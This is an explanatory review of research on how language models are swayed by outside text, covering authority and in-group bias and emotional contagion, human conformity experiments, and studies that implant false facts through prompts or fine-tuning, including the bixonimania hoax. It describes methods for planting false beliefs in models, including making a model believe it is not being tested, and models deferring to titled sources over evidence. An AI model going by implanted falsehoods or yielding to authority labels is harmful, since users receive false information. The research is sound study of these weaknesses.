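# Authority bias, in-group bias and emotional contagion in how language models take in outside information

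## The question and the human findings behind it

Large language models generate text by predicting which words are likely to follow the words before them. People increasingly give them outside material, such as web pages, documents, social-media posts and other people's answers. This material changes what the models write, and the change can depend on who appears to be speaking as well as on what the text contains. Psychologists have studied the same dependence in people for more than seventy years. Authority bias is the tendency to give a claim more weight than its source's reliability warrants because of the source's standing. In-group bias is favouring people who belong to one's own group, and emotional contagion is catching another person's emotion. Experiments can test whether language models show counterparts of these biases and how closely they resemble the human ones.

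One test in *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (Bian, Lin and colleagues, 2023) asked ChatGPT whether water is poisonous. It answered that water is essential for life and harmful only in excess. The researchers also prepared invented texts to place above such questions. One was a tweet, with hashtags, saying scientists had just discovered that water is highly toxic. Another was written as a research paper, with an introduction, a reference to the World Health Organization and a remark on the polar structure of the water molecule. With the paper above the question, ChatGPT replied that water can be highly toxic to living organisms because it disrupts cellular homeostasis, then added that most water is safe and that water is not poisonous in general. Alpaca, a smaller model, given the same paper and question, answered only "Yes". Across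 the full set of such false statements, the papers led to more wrong answers than the tweets did.

A language model gets information from training and from context. Training uses a very large body of text to adjust the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output. Whatever the model can state about water unaided comes from training. Context is the text the model receives when it answers, including the question, any instructions, and the document or post that comes with them. This text doesn't change the parameters, so it influences the model only while it stays in the conversation. Developers can also train an existing model further on new text, which is called fine-tuning, and the result carries over to every later conversation. Bian and colleagues write of changing a model's "memory", but the false paper about water changed the model's stated belief, meaning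 the answer it gives when asked, without changing anything the model had stored.

Instruction tuning fine-tunes a text predictor into an assistant by training it on requests paired with good responses. Alpaca's makers used 52,000 such pairs. Many developers then add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the model is trained on their preferences. Both steps reward the model for using what the user supplies. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) suggest that this habit may extend to deference toward any answer with a person's name or title attached, a mechanism they consider plausible but did not test.

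The 2023 study ran three experiments on three models: the May 2023 version of ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), Vicuna, with 13 billion parameters, and Alpaca, with 7 billion. In the first experiment, Bian and colleagues took 20 false statements like the one about water, wrote each in four styles, from tweet to research paper, and asked the models 180 factual questions. In the second, on opinions, they gave the models a text arguing one side of a debate topic, such as whether esports belong in the Olympics, and varied its style and supposed source, from "your best friend" to "your enemy". For the third, they generated 800 Twitter posts about fictional events, in seven emotional versions and a neutral one, and asked the models how willing they were to share each post and what they would reply. The team concluded that outside information shapes the memories, opinions and behaviour of language models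 in ways that mirror human authority bias, in-group bias, a preference for positive emotion, and emotional contagion. Developers have long since replaced all three models, but the claim is still worth testing, and how far the word "mirror" is justified depends on what the human experiments found.

### Credible sources and unanimous groups

The classic test of source credibility kept the text fixed and changed only the named source. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students in a Yale history course a booklet of four short articles on disputed questions of the day. One article was about whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic-powered submarine. Some booklets listed the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its source, and others listed the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Five days earlier, in what looked like an unrelated survey,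 93.7% of the class had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1.3% had said the same of Pravda.

The main analysis covered the 61 students who attended all three sessions, which gave 244 readings of an article. A net 23.0% of readings under a trusted name moved the student toward the article's position, compared with 6.6% under a distrusted name. But the name made no measurable difference to how well the students learned the facts. They got 84.0% of quiz items right for trusted sources and 81.5% for distrusted ones.

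Four weeks later the gap had closed. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by 10.7 percentage points, while agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4. Hovland and Weiss suggested that this "sleeper effect" occurs because people remember an argument but stop connecting it with the source that made them reject it. The sample was small, and the results varied by topic. For an article on the future of cinemas, the distrusted columnist persuaded slightly more students than *Fortune* magazine did. Without a neutral source for comparison, Hovland and Weiss could not tell whether a respected source makes an argument more persuasive or a disreputable one makes it less so, though they leaned toward the second explanation.

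*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes experiments that tested whether people would go along with a group that gave wrong answers without arguing for them. A student sat in a group and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The rest of the group were working with the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. People who match such lines alone are wrong less than 1% of the time. The 123 students tested under group pressure went along with the wrong majority in 36.8% of their judgements, although about a quarter of them never did.

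Errors rose with the size of the majority, but only up to three opponents. Students erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two, 31.8% against three and 31.2% against fifteen. Unanimity mattered more than size. One partner who gave the correct answer cut errors to a quarter of their former level, and even a dissenter who was further from the truth than the majority cut them to 9%.

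Later experiments have reproduced the effect, though at somewhat lower rates than Asch found. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern and found an error rate of 33%. Paying participants for correct answers lowered it to 25%. On political questions, which have no correct answer, 38% of responses conformed. They also cite an earlier meta-analysis of 44 close replications, which found an average error rate of 25%.

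Asch's subjects gave different reasons for yielding when he interviewed them afterwards. Some said they had quickly decided that they were wrong and the others right. Others had not wanted to spoil the experimenter's results, or had taken their disagreement for a personal defect that they needed to hide. Social psychologists distinguish informational influence, in which a person treats other people's answers as evidence about the world, from normative influence, in which a person feels pressure to agree in order to fit in. The Bern payments help to separate the two, because people paid for accuracy give up money when they go along with a wrong answer. Errors fell, which suggests that some of the yielding had been social, but they remained far above the rate for people answering alone.

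Normative influence has no obvious counterpart in language models. Bajaj and Tiganj point out that a model in an experiment faces neither approval nor embarrassment. Its conformity therefore has to come from learned habits, instruction-following or some implicit estimate of who is reliable, so a model may conform at the same rate as Asch's participants but for different reasons.

### Groups without a history

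Henri Tajfel concluded in Scientific American's *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (1970) that merely dividing people into groups appears to be enough to cause discrimination, even without a history of hostility or a conflict of interest. InThinking, a revision site for school students, describes one of the designs. Forty-eight boys aged 14 and 15 rated paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky without knowing which artist had painted which. The experimenters then split the boys into two groups at random, telling each boy that he had preferred one of the two painters. Each boy awarded points to two others, one from his own group and one from the other. According to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*, boys in this line of research gave significantly more points to their own group. Psychologists call these minimal groups because their labels mean nothing, so any in-group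 bias must come from membership itself.

A boy who gives his own group more points does not necessarily think its members are better judges. A later experiment, reported in *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are* (Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues, 1990), connected group membership with judgement by placing psychology students in Asch's situation and varying the identity of the majority. InThinking's *Abrams et al (1990)* gives the procedure and the figures. Three people working with the experimenter posed as either fellow psychology students or students of ancient history, and all gave the same wrong answer on nine of the 18 trials. The participant answered aloud in half of the sessions, and in the other half kept the score sheet and could write down an answer without the others hearing it.

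When participants answered aloud, they followed the psychology students on an average of 5.23 of the nine trials (58%) and the ancient historians on 0.75 (8%). In private the figures were 3.00 (33%) and 2.33 (26%), and that difference was not statistically significant. Language model researchers now cite the public figures as a human benchmark, sometimes with an error. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) compares 58% and 8% with an "identity-neutral baseline" of 32%, but 32% is the average over all four conditions, 138 conforming answers out of a possible 432. The experiment compared an in-group with an out-group and had no condition without group identities. Only a loose comparison with Asch's results can therefore suggest how far conformity to either group differs from conformity to a neutral majority.

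The gap collapsed when participants answered in private, and this result matters more for the comparison with models. Psychology students and ancient historians can presumably judge the length of a line equally well, so the large difference in public is hard to explain as a difference in evidence. Abrams and colleagues concluded that being observed creates normative pressure only when the observers belong to one's own group. Their participants also reported more uncertainty when the in-group contradicted them, which suggests some informational influence as well. In their view, both kinds of influence depend on a person seeing the source as a member of their own group. A language model has no such private score sheet, so an experiment that gives it a group label and records its answer cannot separate the two influences as the 1990 design did.

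### Memory and emotion

The 2023 factual experiment drew on research into the misinformation effect, in which inaccurate information that people receive after an event becomes part of what they later remember of it. Bian and colleagues took their design from a memory study that used eight realistic scenarios and accompanying counterfactual descriptions. The parallel is loose because people in such a study recall an earlier experience when the false description is no longer in view. The water case was closer to an open-book exam with an inaccurate book, since the false paper appeared directly above the question and the instructions told the model to reason from the given information as well as its own knowledge.

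The best-known human evidence for emotional contagion through text is an experiment on Facebook. Segelken and Shackford (2014), in *'Emotional contagion' sweeps Facebook*, report that researchers at the company and two universities reduced either the positive or the negative posts in the news feeds of 689,003 randomly selected users for a week. People who saw fewer positive posts used more negative words in their own, and people who saw fewer negative posts used more positive words. The effect was so small that only a very large sample could reveal it. The researchers counted emotional words, which cannot show whether users felt different or merely matched the tone around them. Any study that scores the tone of a model's replies has the same ambiguity. The experiment is also known for the questions it raised about informed consent and the chance to opt out, after which PNAS, the journal that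 had published it, issued an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*.

### When deference is rational

Giving way to a better-informed source is often the correct thing to do, so a shift toward an expert does not in itself prove bias. Probability theory supplies a standard for how large the shift should be. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and a judge has confidence *p* that A is correct. An adviser, who names the correct answer with probability *r* whichever one it is, says B. If A is correct, the adviser has made a mistake, which happens with probability 1 − *r*. If B is correct, the adviser is right, which happens with probability *r*. Bayes' rule multiplies the judge's original odds by the ratio of these two probabilities:

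odds of A against B after the advice = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*)/*r*

Suppose a judge is 90% sure of A, which is odds of 9 to 1, and an adviser who is right 80% of the time says B. The advice favours B by 4 to 1, so the odds become 9 to 4, and the probability of A falls to 9/13, or 69%. The judge should be less sure but stay with A. If the adviser is right 95% of the time, the advice favours B by 19 to 1. The odds become 9 to 19, the probability of A falls to 9/28, or 32%, and the judge should switch. The odds are even when the adviser's reliability, *r*, equals the judge's initial confidence, *p*, so the judge should switch when *r* exceeds *p*.

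The rule assumes that the adviser's errors are independent of the judge's and, when there are several advisers, that their errors are also independent of one another. If two independent advisers who are each right 80% of the time both say B, their answers favour B by 16 to 1. The judge's confidence in A then falls from 90% to 36%, although neither adviser alone would have justified a switch. If the second adviser copied the first, the second answer adds no evidence, and confidence in A should stay at the 69% justified by the first answer. Many of the students who yielded in Asch's experiments went along with the others despite suspecting that they were following the first person to answer, which makes the students' yielding hard to defend as a use of evidence.

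Authority bias, by this standard, is the part of a shift in belief that exceeds what *r* can justify. Research papers are right more often than tweets, so a paper should shift a reader's belief more. But someone who is 99.99% sure that water is not poisonous should still be about 99.8% sure after reading a contrary source that is right 95% of the time. A model that answers "Yes" was therefore much less confident to begin with, gave too much weight to the format of a research paper, or took the question to be about the contents of the text. Labels such as "friend" and "enemy" are harder to assess, because an enemy may have a motive to mislead. A random label such as Klee or Kandinsky carries no information about reliability, so if a judge weighs the two groups differently on a question of fact, all of the difference is bias.

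## How outside text changes the facts and opinions a model states

In the first two experiments of the 2023 study, Bian and colleagues measured how much one added text changes a model's answers. They tested facts first, where answers can be checked for accuracy, and then debate topics, where they could only measure how much the answer changed.

### False statements and the questions around them

Of the 20 false statements, seven contradict common knowledge, such as that sound travels faster than light or that a day has 24.5 hours. Eight are invented news, such as North Korea winning the football World Cup. Three are mathematical, such as that pi equals 3, and two are fictional. ChatGPT wrote one text for each statement in each of the four styles, and the researchers removed any sign that the texts were fiction. They then asked each model nine questions per statement, with one text at a time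 above the question. This gave 720 answers per model to compare with its answers to the same 180 questions without a text.

The questions varied in how closely they related to the false statement. For the claim that water is highly toxic, the direct questions, one of them in Chinese, asked whether water is toxic or poisonous. The indirect questions, which needed one step of reasoning, asked whether water is drinkable, whether thirsty people want to drink it, and whether food containing it is edible. The peripheral questions, which needed several steps, asked whether people must bake food completely dry before eating it, whether life started in water, and whether water makes up 55–70% of a living human body.

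Without a text, ChatGPT answered more than 95% of each kind of question correctly. With one of the false texts placed before the question, its accuracy fell to 32.9% on direct questions, 47.1% on indirect ones and 53.3% on peripheral ones. Vicuna and Alpaca also lost accuracy on all three kinds. One false text could therefore cause wrong answers even to questions it didn't address, although accuracy fell less when the question was less closely related to the text.

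Bian and colleagues attribute this spread to the way a language model stores knowledge across many layers and parameters. That would explain the effects of changing the parameters, but text in the context doesn't change them. A simpler account is that the model reasoned from the text wherever it implied an answer and otherwise used what it had learned in training. For example, a paper on the toxicity of water directly implies that water is poisonous. It is relevant to baking only if the model works out what follows from that, and it implies very little about where life began.

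The percentages also depend on how the answers were graded. Ten volunteers aged 21 to 24 marked them. Two or three people judged each answer, and the majority decided. Their guidelines counted an answer as correct if it pointed out the error in the text, asked for more evidence or declined to judge, and as wrong if it accepted even part of the false statement or used it in its reasoning. ChatGPT's reply that water can be highly toxic but is not poisonous in general would be marked wrong, as would Alpaca's plain "Yes". The figure of 32.9% therefore means that about two-thirds of the direct answers accepted or used at least part of the false statement, though some may have accepted only a little of it.

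Some of the statements are also much easier to rule out than others. A news report should not persuade a model that a triangle has four sides. But in one invented story Beyoncé leaves music to play professional soccer, and in another Coca-Cola releases an electric car. Either could have happened after the model's training ended, and a news report is usually good evidence for such an event. By the Bayesian standard, a model that starts with less confidence should revise its belief more, so part of the drop in accuracy may reflect reasonable updating.

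### Text in context and text in training

Alpaca's parameters are public, so Bian and colleagues could compare the effect of reading a false text with the effect of being trained on it. They trained the model on the invented texts using either full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter, or low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of additional parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They then asked the questions with no text before them. The table gives the percentage of Alpaca's answers that the volunteers marked correct.

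| Condition | Direct | Indirect | Peripheral | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false information | 83.3 | 83.3 | 76.7 | 81.1 |
| Full fine-tuning on 1,846 texts | 73.3 | 69.2 | 60.0 | 67.5 |
| LoRA on 80 texts | 66.7 | 65.8 | 59.6 | 64.0 |
| LoRA on 1,846 texts | 60.0 | 53.8 | 57.1 | 56.9 |
| One text in context | 32.9 | 40.0 | 45.4 | 39.4 |

Alpaca's score fell by about 42 percentage points with one text in context, compared with 24 after LoRA training on the larger set of texts and 14 after full fine-tuning. The team concluded that language models are more sensitive to text in context than to training data.

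The table cannot support a ranking of the two training methods, because LoRA ran for 1,000 passes over the texts and full fine-tuning for 20. Bian and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning may need more training to alter what a model learned from its original, much larger body of text. The comparison with the context condition is also uneven, because that model had the relevant false text in its context, while the trained model had to produce the false claim from its parameters alone.

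The losses from training also follow a different pattern. In context, Alpaca lost 50 points on direct questions and 31 on peripheral ones, so the loss was smaller on questions further from the false claim, as it was for ChatGPT. After full fine-tuning, it lost 10 points on direct questions and 17 on peripheral ones. If Alpaca had only learned that water is toxic, it should have lost most on the direct questions. This looks more like a general loss of ability, which long training on a narrow set of texts can cause. But each baseline figure rests on only 60 answers, so differences this small could be chance. The study also had no control model trained equally long on true texts, which would have helped to distinguish a learned false claim from a general loss of ability.

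### Repeating a claim and believing it

Bian and colleagues describe all of these results as changes to the models' memory. That description fits Alpaca after fine-tuning, but not the effect of a text in context. In that case, a wrong answer may only show that the model followed the instruction to reason from the text. Later experiments have tried to distinguish claims that a model merely goes along with from claims that it treats as knowledge.

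Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, proposed three tests of "belief depth". A deeply held fact should influence tasks that depend on it only indirectly, survive scrutiny and direct challenge, and be represented inside the model in the same way as facts from ordinary training. The team implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, whose parameters Meta has made public. One was that cooks normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The team then asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe the safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment.

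One way the researchers implanted a fact was to put it in the prompt. For each fact, another model wrote 20 prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the most effective one. Llama then applied the false fact widely, even in the indirect tasks, unless the fact was blatantly absurd. Bian and colleagues had found a similar spread from direct to peripheral questions two years earlier. But Llama tended to return to the truth when the researchers warned it that it had learned something false and asked it to answer from common sense. It also often abandoned the false fact when a second model argued against it over four turns of conversation. Bian and colleagues asked each question in a fresh conversation and never challenged an answer, so their 2023 experiment could not have revealed this weakness.

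Another clue is whether a model names the source of the claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, placed false facts in a labelled field of the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. One was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. Another model judged whether each response followed the fact and whether it cited the prompt. In one test of 80 false facts, the unmodified Qwen3-8B, a small open model, followed the fact in 30% of its responses, but did so without citing the prompt in only 8%. In tasks that depended on a fact indirectly, it almost always cited the prompt when it followed the fact.

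The 2023 answers already included this kind of attribution. With the false paper above the question, ChatGPT's reply about water began "Based on the information presented in the research paper", and Vicuna's began in nearly the same way. Sutradhar and Roger would score both as failures to believe the claim, but the 2023 volunteers had no category for an answer that reported a paper's contents without endorsing them. Alpaca's one-word answer doesn't show whether it was only reporting the paper, and neither does any other answer that leaves out its source.

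Sutradhar and Roger also examined the model's internal state with a method called a Jacobian lens, which translates the state at an intermediate stage into the words it points toward. They measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared. In the unmodified model, these words appeared much more strongly than usual when the prompt contained a false fact, even while the model processed responses that treated the fact as true. A different version of the model had written those responses, but the result was similar when the researchers examined only the model's processing of the prompt.

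Slocum and colleagues got a less clear result with a simpler instrument, a statistical classifier (or probe) trained to tell true from false answers to general-knowledge questions by the model's internal state. When they applied it to facts implanted by prompting, it classified most of the false versions as true and the correct versions as false. The disagreement may partly come from the different prompts, since Llama received the most persuasive of 20 prompts and Qwen only a bare statement. The probe may also have detected what was true within the conversation, which need not match what the model would state outside it. Neither instrument can establish what a model believes, but the collapse under challenge and the frequent attribution both count against calling the effect of a prompt a change of memory.

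### Facts implanted by training

Training can produce a more durable change if the material is plentiful and varied. Slocum and colleagues found synthetic document fine-tuning the most effective method. It starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the false fact is true, including the background and consequences. A language model then invents many types of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and writes and revises them. The researchers fine-tune the target model on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the ordinary pages, the model tends to bring up the implanted fact without being asked.

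Safety researchers use the method to study how a model behaves in situations they cannot easily stage, such as one in which it believes nobody is testing it.

Facts implanted in this way influenced indirect tasks about as much as facts given in the prompt did, and most of them survived challenge. Llama usually kept its false belief when the researchers warned it about the training, and it often failed to find the error in a text that contained the false fact. In debates, it often tried to persuade its opponent. The researchers also let another model, Qwen3-32B, reason for up to about 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words) before answering, but this had almost no effect on the implanted beliefs.

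Training a model on false claims worked less well when the claims were implausible. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified the claim as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text containing it. More demanding probes could also tell most of the implanted falsehoods from true statements, but not the most plausible ones, which concerned recent events. Slocum and colleagues caution that a detectable difference does not prove disbelief, because the probes may have picked up on the wording of the synthetic documents, which used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages did.

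These results weaken Bian and colleagues' general conclusion from Alpaca. Their training set held about 92 texts per false statement, which the LoRA runs repeated up to 1,000 times. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents about a single fact and identified their variety as a key reason the fact spread to new tasks. Context had the larger effect in 2023, but weak training likely explains much of that lead. With better training, the two methods have similar effects on calm, indirect questions, and the trained fact holds up better when somebody disputes it.

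A model's tendency to treat statements in its prompt as separate from its own knowledge depends on its training, and further training can weaken it. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many different false facts, each preceded by a statement of its fact in the labelled field, so that the model would treat any new statement in that field as something it already knew. On simple questions about facts it had never seen in training, the share of responses that used the fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after 10,000. The internal signs of falsity also largely disappeared.

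The new belief was still shallower than one implanted by training on a single fact, especially when a user pushed back. A further stage of training rewarded the model for using the fact without naming its source. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that this may have taught the model to stop mentioning the source without changing how strongly it believed the fact. They worked with models of 7 to 27 billion parameters and expect that more capable models could be harder to convince, because those models have firmer knowledge and are better able to notice when something conflicts with it.

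The difference between belief and compliance may matter little for some purposes. Sutradhar and Roger tried their method in scenarios that test whether a model will misbehave, and it did not clearly work better than putting the same text in an ordinary prompt. The small models often already acted as if they believed the text in the prompt. A false statement can affect what a model does without any sign that the model has accepted it.

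### The invented disease bixonimania

Outside the laboratory, it is often unclear whether a model got a false claim from its training or from its context. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania to show her students how information enters language models. Its supposed symptoms were sore eyes and discoloured eyelids, and its supposed cause was blue light from screens. In spring 2024 her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers released before peer review).

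The claim spread even though the preprints contained obvious signs of a hoax. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* lists several, including a lead author whose name translates as "lying loser", an acknowledgment thanking colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and an explicit statement that the entire paper was made up. Bian and colleagues, by contrast, had removed such signs from their texts.

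Smithsonian magazine's account of the chatbots' answers comes from a report that Nature published in April 2026. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as an intriguing and relatively rare condition, and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might be bixonimania. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, which already suggests that it exists. Others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light, which is stronger evidence that the chatbots had taken in the false claim. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said that when she described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned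 her screen time.

Osmanovic Thunström mainly attributes the chatbots' answers to training. She designed the hoax around Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that developers use to train language models. But training is unlikely to explain the earliest answers, because the first blog post appeared in mid-March 2024 and the first preprint on 26 April, and chatbots were already repeating the claim in April. Developers normally need months to collect new pages, train a model on them and release it. Live web search could have supplied the posts within days, and Copilot was built around Microsoft's search engine. Osmanovic Thunström also mentions that chatbots now take in information from the internet in real time.

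Later answers could have come from a web search or from the models' parameters. Columbia Journalism Review describes chatbots as inconsistent in deciding when to search the web, so the absence of links in an answer doesn't show which source it came from. Asking the same model the same question with search on and off would help to distinguish them, but the published accounts describe no such test. The bixonimania case is therefore good evidence that a few planted pages can change what chatbots tell people, though only weak evidence that those pages had entered the models' parameters.

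Human authors also passed on the false claim. The medical journal Cureus published a study of dark skin around the eyes that cited one of the preprints, and Osmanovic Thunström believes that this citation made the disease look more credible to the chatbots. The editor-in-chief withdrew the study in March 2026. The notice (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026, *Retraction*) gives three irrelevant references as the reason, one of them to a fictitious disease, and records that the study's authors disagree with the decision. Several chatbots began giving corrected answers after Nature's report. Live search would also explain that change, since a chatbot that searched for the disease could now find articles about the hoax.

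### Opinions on debate topics

For the second experiment, Bian and colleagues took 20 topics from debating competitions, ranging from school uniforms to contact with extraterrestrial civilisations. For each side of each topic, ChatGPT wrote a tweet, a forum post, a speech and a research paper, making 160 texts in all. It also wrote five poll questions per topic, modelled on those of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Each question had five possible answers, from "Completely agree" to "Completely disagree", which the researchers converted into scores from +2 to −2. The sign of a score showed which side of the debate the answer supported.

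Five questions covered whether esports belong in the Olympics. One was whether esports can inspire the next generation of athletes, and complete agreement scored +2. Another was whether the Olympics should be only for sports that require physical activity, and complete agreement scored −2 because it supported the opposite side. A model that completely agreed with the first and somewhat disagreed with the second would score +2 and +1, an average of 1.5 in favour of esports. A model that always chose "Completely agree" would average +0.4 over all five questions, whichever text it had read, so a fixed habit of agreeing could not explain a difference in scores between the two texts.

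All three models moved toward the side they had just read, but by very different amounts. The study's test statistics correspond to average shifts of about 1.1 and 1.4 standard deviations for ChatGPT, depending on the side, compared with 0.7 and 0.4 for Vicuna and 0.3 on both sides for Alpaca. These figures are only approximate because the conversion treats all the answers as independent, although the same 100 questions recurred with texts in different styles.

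Alpaca's answers may have shifted little because it handled the multiple-choice format poorly. A model that often picks a letter for reasons unrelated to the question will appear resistant to persuasion. In the third experiment, Vicuna and Alpaca could not give eight lettered answers in one reply, so the researchers had to present the posts one at a time. Firmer opinions probably do not explain the small shifts, because reading a single false text had halved Alpaca's accuracy on facts.

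When the researchers showed both texts together, the models' scores returned close to where they had been with no text. The order of the texts made no significant difference, which counts against the idea that the models just follow whatever they read last. The team described the result as a degree of neutrality toward conflicting opinions. It is also consistent with Bayes' rule, under which the answers of two equally reliable advisers who disagree cancel out. But returning to the starting point is neutral only if the model was neutral to begin with, and finding no significant difference does not prove that the two texts cancelled exactly.

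The poll format makes it hard to interpret the shifts as changes of opinion. ChatGPT had generated the questions from the differences between the opposing texts, so the texts often supplied an answer. The researchers also told the models to answer with only a letter. In the factual experiment ChatGPT could begin its answer by referring to the research paper, but here it couldn't separate the speaker's view from its own. The experiment shows that a text changes the opinion a model states immediately afterwards, but not whether the model would defend that opinion in a later conversation or under questioning.

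### Susceptibility across early GPT models

Bian and colleagues repeated the opinion experiment on several of OpenAI's earlier models. The shifts grew significantly from text-davinci-001 to text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-001 on human-written examples and on model outputs that people had rated highly, and the later models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The researchers suggest that training models to respond as people prefer may also make them more susceptible to outside text.

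The trend is consistent with that explanation but does not establish it, because successive models also improved in other ways, including at understanding texts and following instructions about answer format. If a model understands an argument better and reliably answers with one of the five letters, the measured shift will be larger even if its tendency to defer has not changed. To isolate the effect of preference training, researchers would need versions of one model that differed only in that training, and a separate check of how well each version understood the texts. The series also ended in 2023, so researchers cannot use it to predict how current models behave.

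Training can change a model's opinions as well as the facts it states. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, researchers fine-tuned models on conversations that expressed either liberal or conservative views, then tested them with direct political questions, broader questions about worldview, and a task that measures gender bias. The ideological shift weakened as the questions moved further from the training conversations, but it still influenced the models' behaviour on practical tasks that weren't requests for an opinion.

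## Source authority: whose word counts for more

Bian and colleagues also compared the four styles of text. A false claim caused more wrong answers when it appeared in a research paper than when it appeared in a tweet, and an argument shifted opinions further, as expected if authority matters. Both effects were clearest in ChatGPT. But a paper differs from a tweet in much more than its authority, so later researchers have kept the claim fixed and changed only the source attached to it.

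### From tweet to research paper

In the factual experiment, all three models gave fewer correct answers with each step in the false claim's source from tweet to blog, news report and research paper. The trend was stronger in ChatGPT and Vicuna than in Alpaca. It was clearest on direct questions and weaker on questions further from the false claim. In the opinion experiment, ChatGPT's answers moved further toward the side it had read with each step from tweet to forum post, speech and research paper. Vicuna's answers followed nearly the same order, and Alpaca's showed no reliable pattern.

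Bian and colleagues summarised these trends with Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how well two orderings agree and runs from −1 to 1. For the perfect orderings they reported p < 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce such a result less than once in a thousand times. But p cannot be that small with only four styles. Four styles can fall in 24 different orders, two of which are perfect (one rising and one falling), so the exact two-sided p is 2/24, or 1/12. A common approximation gives a p of zero for any perfect correlation, however few the points, which probably explains the reported figure.

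In the opinion results, Vicuna's correlation was 0.9 and one of Alpaca's was −0.3, but four levels without ties allow only multiples of 0.2. Five points would allow both values and match the printed p-values. The fifth point may be the condition with no text, in which case part of the correlation only shows that reading an argument has more effect than reading nothing. With five points, Vicuna's 0.9 has an exact p of 1/12 instead of the printed 0.037, and a perfect ordering has an exact p of 1/60.

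The trend may still be real. Each point in the factual experiment averages 180 answers, and testing the individual answers could provide much stronger evidence than testing four averages. All three models also produced the same order in the factual experiment. But they all read the same 80 texts, so if the invented papers happened to be more convincing than the invented tweets, every model would show that difference.

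The papers were probably more convincing. The tweet about water promised details later and the blog post admitted that the idea "sounds crazy", whereas the paper offered a chemical explanation. Among the opinion texts, the paper in favour of Olympic esports defined sport and argued that esports fit the definition, while the tweet had room for only a few assertions. Bian and colleagues balanced the total length of each style in their training sets, but when a model read a single text in context, the text's length still varied with its style, from a few lines to a much longer document. A longer text could also answer more of the poll questions. Style, length and quality of argument varied together, so the experiment cannot show which of them influenced the models.

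The 2023 study also included tests that changed only a label. Labels describing the source's relationship to the reader or its reputation, such as "your enemy" or "a notorious celebrity", affected ChatGPT and Vicuna. Two other tests isolated authority more closely. Bian and colleagues attributed the same opinion texts to either "a policy advisor" or an AI language model, and to Twitter users with 10 to 10 million followers. Neither change significantly affected the models' opinions. The study's evidence for authority bias in facts and opinions therefore comes mainly from differences in style.

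### Professional rank

*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) removed the differences in length and argument by adding one-line hints to multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine. Each hint said which answer a person of a certain rank thought was right, without giving reasons. The medical ranks were first-year student, third-year student, chief resident and board-certified physician. Every question appeared once without a hint, four times with the correct answer endorsed and four times with a wrong one, always in a fresh prompt. The study tested 11 open models with up to 32 billion parameters.

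The clearest gradient came from an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The model answered 54.3% of them correctly without a hint. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of hint added to or subtracted from that score.

| Source of the hint | Correct hint | Wrong hint |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
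| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

A physician's wrong hint left the model with only 18.7% of its answers correct and made it more confident. Mammen and colleagues measured confidence by entropy, which is lower when a model concentrates its probability on fewer answers. Entropy rose by 0.131 after a first-year student's wrong hint and fell by 0.261 after a physician's. The physician figure is an average over all the answers, including those that stayed correct, but more than four-fifths were wrong, so most of the added confidence must have been in wrong answers.

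This isn't enough to show authority bias. A physician probably answers more than 54.3% of medical exam questions correctly, so the model should usually follow the hint. In the experiment, hints from every rank were right half the time, but the model saw each prompt separately and couldn't learn that. A sensible judge who expected physicians to be reliable would also gain a lot from correct hints and lose a lot from wrong ones.

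The models' response to students is harder to defend. A correct hint from a first-year student lowered accuracy by 12.7 points, although Mammen and colleagues describe this effect as near zero. Two of Google's Gemma models lost 8 and 9 points in the same condition. These models seem to have moved away from what the student recommended. Advice from anyone who does better than guessing is some evidence for an answer, so it should not make a model less likely to choose it.

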